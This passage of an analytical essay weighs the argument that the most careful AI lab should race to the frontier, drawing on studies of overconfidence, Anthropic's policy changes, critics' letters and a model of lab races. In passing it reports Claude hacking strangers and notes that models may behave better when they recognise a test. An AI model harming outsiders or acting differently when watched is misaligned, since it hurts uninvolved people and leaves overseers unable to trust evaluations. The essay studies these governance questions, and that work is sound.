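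This limits the safety gap, because a lab cannot lower the chance of catastrophe by more than its own chance of success. If the most careful lab has a 3 percent chance of success, the gap is at most 3 percentage points, however reckless its rivals are. If that lab also has only a 30 percent chance of becoming the leader, its entry lowers the expected chance of catastrophe by less than one point. Each new entrant also shortens the time in which governments might agree to stop, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares want. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they complain that observers grade Anthropic "on a curve" and that even the less reckless companies visibly don't have the problem under control.

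The argument depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic accepts that nobody should build such a system in its own pessimistic scenario. But someone who believes Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 percent can think that a careful lab will probably succeed, and that its chances could be much better than a less careful lab's.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a theory about why the founders disagree with them. They write that some people in 2015 thought aligning a superintelligence might be difficult in the way that rocket launches are difficult, and that "None of them founded OpenAI." In their view, people who expected disaster stayed out, and the companies were founded by people who had found some way to convince themselves it would be fine. They add that AI researchers now say China will build the technology if they don't, although nobody gave this reason at the start. Altman's 2015 email supports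 them, at least in that he named Google as the rival to beat.

They attribute the founders' confidence partly to optimism bias and partly to familiarity with risk. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of human extinction. Anaesthetists were once similarly used to a death rate that stayed more than a hundred times its later level for over two decades. This is a good example because the doctors had plenty of information and still did not see how much safer they could be. Other examples, such as a rocket pioneer killed by his own engine, show only that such mistakes happen. Calling an estimate of 10 to 25 percent optimistic also requires independent grounds for thinking that the true figure is higher, so the diagnosis of bias depends on their technical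 argument.

### Optimism, rank and motive

Psychologists distinguish three errors that this debate tends to conflate. OpenAI may have shown optimism bias when it gave itself four years to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence. Overplacement is wrongly ranking oneself above others. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, whether or not it is true. A founder does this by reading closely about a rival's accidents while excusing similar ones at their own lab.

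These biases affect the safest-lab argument differently. Suppose a lab puts its own chance of causing a catastrophe at 10 percent and its rival's at 20, when the true figures are 30 and 40. The lab is badly overoptimistic about AI but right that the safety gap is 10 points. Overplacement, which is overrating oneself relative to others, makes the gap look larger than it is. Motivated reasoning can distort every number in the calculation, including the risk added by speeding up AI development, which a founder has good reason to want to be small.

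The classic evidence for overplacement is Ola Svenson's 1981 study of drivers. According to Science Serving Society, a traffic safety website, Svenson put each group in a room together, told them that one of them had to be the safest driver and one the least safe, and asked each person for their place in the ranking. 88 percent of the Americans and 77 percent of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) replicated the result in a preregistered study, *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*.

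These drivers may not have been fooling themselves. Only half of drivers can be in the safer half, but Benoît and Dubra (2011) proved in *Apparent Overconfidence* that more than half can rationally believe they probably are. In an invented example, half of all drivers are careful and have a 10 percent chance of an early accident, the other half are careless and have a 50 percent chance, and nobody knows which kind they are. Seventy percent of drivers will have no accident, and 45 in every 70 of those are careful, so a driver with a clean record should be about 64 percent sure of being in the safer half. Seven drivers in ten therefore conclude, correctly, that they are probably safer than the median.

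To detect bias, a researcher has to ask people how sure they are. In the example, drivers who have had an accident should put their chance of being careful at about 17 percent, and the average across all drivers should be exactly 50 percent. A much higher average would mean some drivers were overrating themselves. Later experiments that accounted for Benoît and Dubra's objection found overplacement that a rational population could not produce. The bias is therefore probably real, although Svenson's percentages alone do not prove it.

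This gives the labs only limited comfort. Like most drivers, no lab has yet caused the accident everyone fears, but a lab has no reason to rank itself above its rivals because of a clean record they all share. A lab knows its own precautions better than it knows its rivals', and may rationally think well of its own, but it should expect its rivals to have reassuring private information too.

Moderate overplacement does not necessarily defeat the case for entry. In the invented example of when a lab's entry lowers risk, entry helped with a safety gap of 10 points and did slight harm with a gap of 5, where it removed 2.9 points of risk but added 3. The break-even gap is about 5.3 points, so a lab that believes its gap is 10 would still be right to enter if the true gap were a little over half that. If the true gap is zero, the only remaining benefit is the lab's good influence on its rivals,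 and entry raises the risk of catastrophe by 1.6 points.

### Selection without bias

Existing labs could be too optimistic as a group even if no individual were biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is good for the world, because only one agent has to misjudge it.

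Suppose founding another frontier lab does one unit of harm. Five groups independently estimate its value, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. Each group has a 16 percent chance of overestimating by enough to make the lab look beneficial. The chance that all five get it right is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent. With ten groups, it is 82 percent. The estimates are accurate on average, but the public hears from the founders who went ahead, and their estimates were too high.

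Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone on such judgements. A would-be founder who followed it would ask what it means that other informed people considered the same opportunity and declined.

Two things weaken the application to AI. The founders' errors were hardly independent, since several of them worked together and many read the same essays. If all five groups made identical errors, the chance of a mistaken entry would fall back to 16 percent. The calculation also depends on entry being harmful, which is the point in dispute. If another lab is beneficial, a rule that discourages lone action may keep out the one group that recognized this.

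### Incentives as a rival explanation

Perhaps people don't need a flattering view of their own lab to race. A company whose models fall behind loses customers, investors and staff, so its leaders may knowingly cut corners.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in July 2026 by pairing 338 participants in a simulated race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the greater their own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

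Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it (p = 0.001). Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one statistical model (p = 0.048), not significant in another (p = 0.113), and varied with the player's own previous choice.

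The participants often took risks, even at the highest level of danger, and none of them needed to believe they were more cautious than others to do so. They were not running companies, however, and endangered only themselves.

An insider's account from September 2026 partly supports both explanations. Fortune (2026) quoted Marks, an Anthropic researcher speaking personally, as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This concern is hard to reconcile with simple optimism about AI, though senior staff could fear the technology and still overrate their own company.

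Incentives and bias can reinforce each other, since a founder with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to believe that the company is good for the world. But they need different remedies. An honest outside assessment might correct a founder's inflated view of the lab, but it would do little for one who already sees the danger clearly and fears being overtaken. That founder would need some assurance that rivals will slow down too.

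### Replies to the charge

If five labs each claim to be the safest, at least four are wrong, though one may be right. Outsiders cannot tell which one just from knowing that people tend to flatter themselves, but that tendency is a reason to ignore the claims and look at what the labs do.

Critics have motives too. Yudkowsky and Soares have spent much of their careers warning about AI, and the title of their book leaves them little room to change their minds. They also recall getting little sympathy when they said such things in 2015, which suggests that they did not choose the view for its popularity. Their argument about the difficulty of alignment should be judged on its merits, whatever they have gained from making it, and so should Anthropic's. The forum post *Anthropic & Dario's dream* does this well. It describes Anthropic as honest and trying to be ethical, but "deeply mistaken about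 the difficulty" it faces.

A lab's defender need not be an optimist either. At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might do it anyway.

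Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it was probably good for the world on balance. Frontier companies are well placed to set industry norms, study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, share the evidence and support regulation, and he judged Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He also felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he qualified each of these points. The thought experiment has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and he was wary of any case for the company that relied on it doing the right thing even when that would cripple its business. He believed his own work could do good even if Anthropic as a whole did not.

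Carlsmith planned for the risk of bias. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, negotiated the freedom to keep writing about AI without approval except about his work at Anthropic, and intended to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see Anthropic's shares fall. These precautions can limit motivated reasoning but cannot rule it out, as he acknowledged. One commenter thought the post read as a complete case against taking the job and accused him of straining to justify it. Another replied that Carlsmith simply gave the objections less weight than the first commenter did.

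Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research published for everyone. He wished he were more confident that it would do so "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary."

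## The dispute over Anthropic's lead in 2026

Carlsmith wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if necessary. In February 2026 the company withdrew its closest thing to a promise that it would. Its 2023 RSP had committed it to pause unilaterally (to halt capability work without a binding agreement that others would halt too) if a model crossed a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 abandoned what Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called "unilateral commitments to slow or stop", in a list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin added that Anthropic had supplemented the RSP with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contained nothing binding about models used inside the company.

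Dario Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since nobody in 2023 knew where the thresholds should be, and a company that stops because of a badly chosen threshold gives up its position for no benefit. But a promise to pause is only useful if it binds the company when it would rather continue. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Under the old policy, a test result could force a halt. Now the company's leaders have to change their minds first, and motivated reasoning could prevent that.

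By the autumn Amodei was asking the whole field to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps, which he later summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic took the first of these steps without waiting for others.

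On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Calvin attributes to Anthropic the comment, made after the accord, that "you can't do safety from second place." Taken literally, this would mean that only one company at a time can do safety work. Amodei takes a milder view in a footnote to the November essay, where he wrote that a company can still pull its rivals upward when it isn't in front, but less powerfully.

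### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Anthropic's handling of a leaked AI bill it had drafted for Congress prompted Calvin's nine-item list. Some items concerned scale: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Others concerned conduct. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. After incidents in which Claude hacked strangers, Anthropic had also written to Congress that the cause was a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but it later walked back the letter.

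Amodei replied on X on October 21. He called the items about scale ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the second-place remark and the bill better, and took responsibility for them. But he suggested that a company that never makes such mistakes is probably being too cautious. He then gave his own list of nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included its support for California's AI safety law SB 53, its refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude.

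The clearest case is Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos-class models. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who were defending computer systems. Amodei thought that by waiting, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

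The safest-lab argument holds only if the lab will use its position for safety even when that hurts its business, and four months without general sales of its best model is a real sacrifice. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on the list involved sacrifices and doesn't consider any of them a nefarious scheme, but he suspects that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. The Mythos delay held back a product and gave defenders time to prepare, but it didn't require Anthropic to slow its research on the next model. The old RSP had promised a halt to that work.

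### Zarkesh's letter

On November 26, a former employee made a more searching criticism of Anthropic than Calvin, who was judging it from outside. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining in October 2024 to train Claude to operate computers, rising to lead a research infrastructure team, and quitting about three months before writing the letter. One reason was that Zarkesh "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed."

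Zarkesh does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and describes Anthropic as selecting for altruistic people, its founding premise as sincere, and Amodei as driven by care for the world. In Zarkesh's account, the problem arises from these virtues. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead also does good, which makes compromises for that purpose easier to excuse. Zarkesh grew disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

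According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The second position matches Amodei's public statements in 2022, when he thought Anthropic shouldn't be racing ahead. Zarkesh counts the pause commitment, which Anthropic has since removed, among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

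Zarkesh says Anthropic did harm by pushing the frontier, helping Chinese developers who trained their models on Claude's outputs, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. Zarkesh also says Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude toward competitors and China got in the way of cooperation.

The letter's most original point is that Anthropic has an institutional incentive to think badly of those competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. Anthropic is pushing ahead largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead, so the more charitably it judges its competitors, the harder its own acceleration is to justify. Staff feel this personally. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to consider that work they had been proud of might have made the world worse, and did not see the extent of their own motivated reasoning until after leaving.

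The safety gap is the difference between two risks, so overplacement can result from a lab overestimating its rivals' risk, even if it judges its own correctly. The gap also narrows when rivals become safer, so a lab that believes in its own good influence should expect to need its lead less over time. In an invented example, Anthropic has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival has a 20 percent chance. If the rival copies Anthropic's precautions and its risk falls to 12 percent, the world is safer, but the case for Anthropic leading is weaker, because the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to two while acceleration is as dangerous as before.

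Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which labs normally guard closely. Labs need a shared measure of progress to agree on a speed limit, and Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch." Someone primed to distrust OpenAI could call it a manoeuvre, and Zarkesh admits that OpenAI may well expect a limit based on perplexity to suit it. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Zarkesh worries that every possible mechanism will have flaws like these, and that Anthropic will struggle to tell its honest objections from its competitive ones.

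Zarkesh's account, as a former insider's, is good evidence of how people at Anthropic reason, but weaker evidence of the company's net effect on the world, which insiders can't observe either. Zarkesh also spent the three months after leaving in hundreds of conversations with employees at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, which may have corrected some biases but may also have introduced others. The letter credits Anthropic with recent sacrifices that a company unable to risk its position would not have made: letting in the outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Zarkesh wants Anthropic to use its influence, and thinks the case for the company's existence no longer has to rest on a low opinion of everyone else.

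In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, said he was unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition (So8res, 2026). But he was confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complained that when the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering by saying the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high." An executive who says the race compels him to build AI has a particular duty to tell the public how dangerous the race is.

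### What a lead is for

Amodei and his outside defenders give different reasons for wanting Anthropic in front. Amodei's reason is that Anthropic can influence other companies. In the November essay he wrote that the race to the top is meant to set an example that the market then spreads, and denied that it is a matter of finishing a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. His main evidence is still recruitment. He asks people who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why, and says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

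He thinks the race to the top works better from the lead, but he acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Since he thinks the strategy also works to some extent from behind, he has to show that the extra influence of being first instead of a close second outweighs the extra acceleration. He offers no estimate of either, only his judgement that Anthropic's record validates the strategy.

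The other reason for a lead is that it gives a careful developer time for safety research. In 2015 Scott Alexander warned that publishing research would take away a careful developer's head start over a careless one. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) explains how developers should use that head start. His first choice, Plan A, is a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, under Plan C the companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasted. They would "burn the lead" by spending the time on safety research instead of further capability, then release a superintelligence at the last possible moment before a careless company overtook them. Alexander wants them to stop as late as possible so that they can study, and use, AI systems on the brink of superintelligence.

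SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what others do and that their staff should quit. He thinks this throws away Plan C while raising the chance of Plan A little or not at all. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that a global pause may well fail and that the world needs a fallback. But he doubts that moderate versions of stopping would damage the fallback, and thinks they would probably help it on balance.

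Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had a more basic objection. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compared Plan C with an openly jingoistic call for America to win the race. He wrote that the tone was very different, but both came down to "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone and his second is a pause among the careful companies. That does differ from simply racing, but Plan C works better the further ahead the careful companies are, which gives them a reason to go fast until they stop.

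Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Amodei on debate at OpenAI, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest kind of pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a plan in which one frontier lab announces that it has stopped training more capable models and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If this doesn't lead other labs to pause, it resumes training. The lab can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and can refine the definition with those competitors later.

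Irving doesn't think it would be easier for every lab to promise to pause if the others do, because each would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. His own plan, in which one lab pauses first, has the same problem, since that lab must eventually decide whether any others have followed, but it faces that decision only after it has paused and its rivals have seen it do so.

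### How much time there would be

Alexander gave leads of two and six months as examples. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be less than one month when it matters. This is one person's forecast, and it is consistent with Amodei's claim that Anthropic was several months ahead in February, because a lead can disappear quickly. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

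A short lead hurts Alexander's plan more than Irving's. It leaves a lab hardly any lead time to use up, but it also means the lab has less to lose if it tries a pause and fails.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America's offer of a deal is serious, and then wants a very hard push for an international agreement. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

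Anthropic's own first step was much smaller. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it left him almost speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, for which the waits would total 84 days. Amodei did call the offer an experiment and a "first small step."

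Gan uses a mathematical model to explain why the number of labs that slow down matters so much. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but considers only its share of the danger, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

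| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 4.1% |

When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls less than it would if every lab adopted that pace. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab. Audits without a speed limit, as in the White House accord, do not slow the race either. Even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, racing would carry a 53.6 percent chance of catastrophe.

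Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose other settings so that racing labs would behave as the scenario assumes. The comparison between racing and a common rule is more informative than the absolute figures. Removing the prize alone closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk, or 69 percent if the danger at full speed is only 25 percent. In an ideal case where every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace, which is a surprising point in favour of OpenAI's original openness. But real labs would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

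Gan's formulas also give a rough estimate of what a lab gains by using its lead for safety work. If a lab stopped capability research and moved all of that computing power to safety for one month, the danger at each later stage of its own AI would fall by about 17 percent. Six months would lower it by about two thirds. These figures leave out the danger from models already in use during the pause, and they depend on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces danger. A month would therefore help but leave most of that danger in place. Gan also assumes that the three labs are alike, as Armstrong and colleagues did for the teams in their model. Gan can therefore show that one lab's restraint has little effect, but not whether it matters which lab is ahead.

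### Can anyone measure which lab is safest?

CA23 criticises Anthropic but credits it with models that are "obviously" less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. That difference would count towards a real safety gap, but it is between the companies' current models, and the next release could reverse it.

Tests shared by all the labs could in principle settle such comparisons. Zarkesh thinks they may be too difficult to run, because it is getting harder to measure how models go wrong. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

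The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index instead uses a panel of experts to grade the companies on their policies, disclosures and plans. Anthropic ranked first in the Winter 2025 edition, with a C+. That grade predates the change to the RSP, which illustrates a weakness of grading policies, since a company can quickly rewrite them. The index also rewards a lab for publishing its plans, which is useful to outsiders but does not show that the lab will carry them out.

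The difference between labs that matters for the safest-lab argument is what each would do if it had a system more dangerous than any it has now and a competitor was a few weeks behind. Tests of today's models and policy grades don't measure that. Embedded evaluators might come closest, because they could watch a company decide whether to hold a model back, but comparing labs would require evaluators with similar access at each one.
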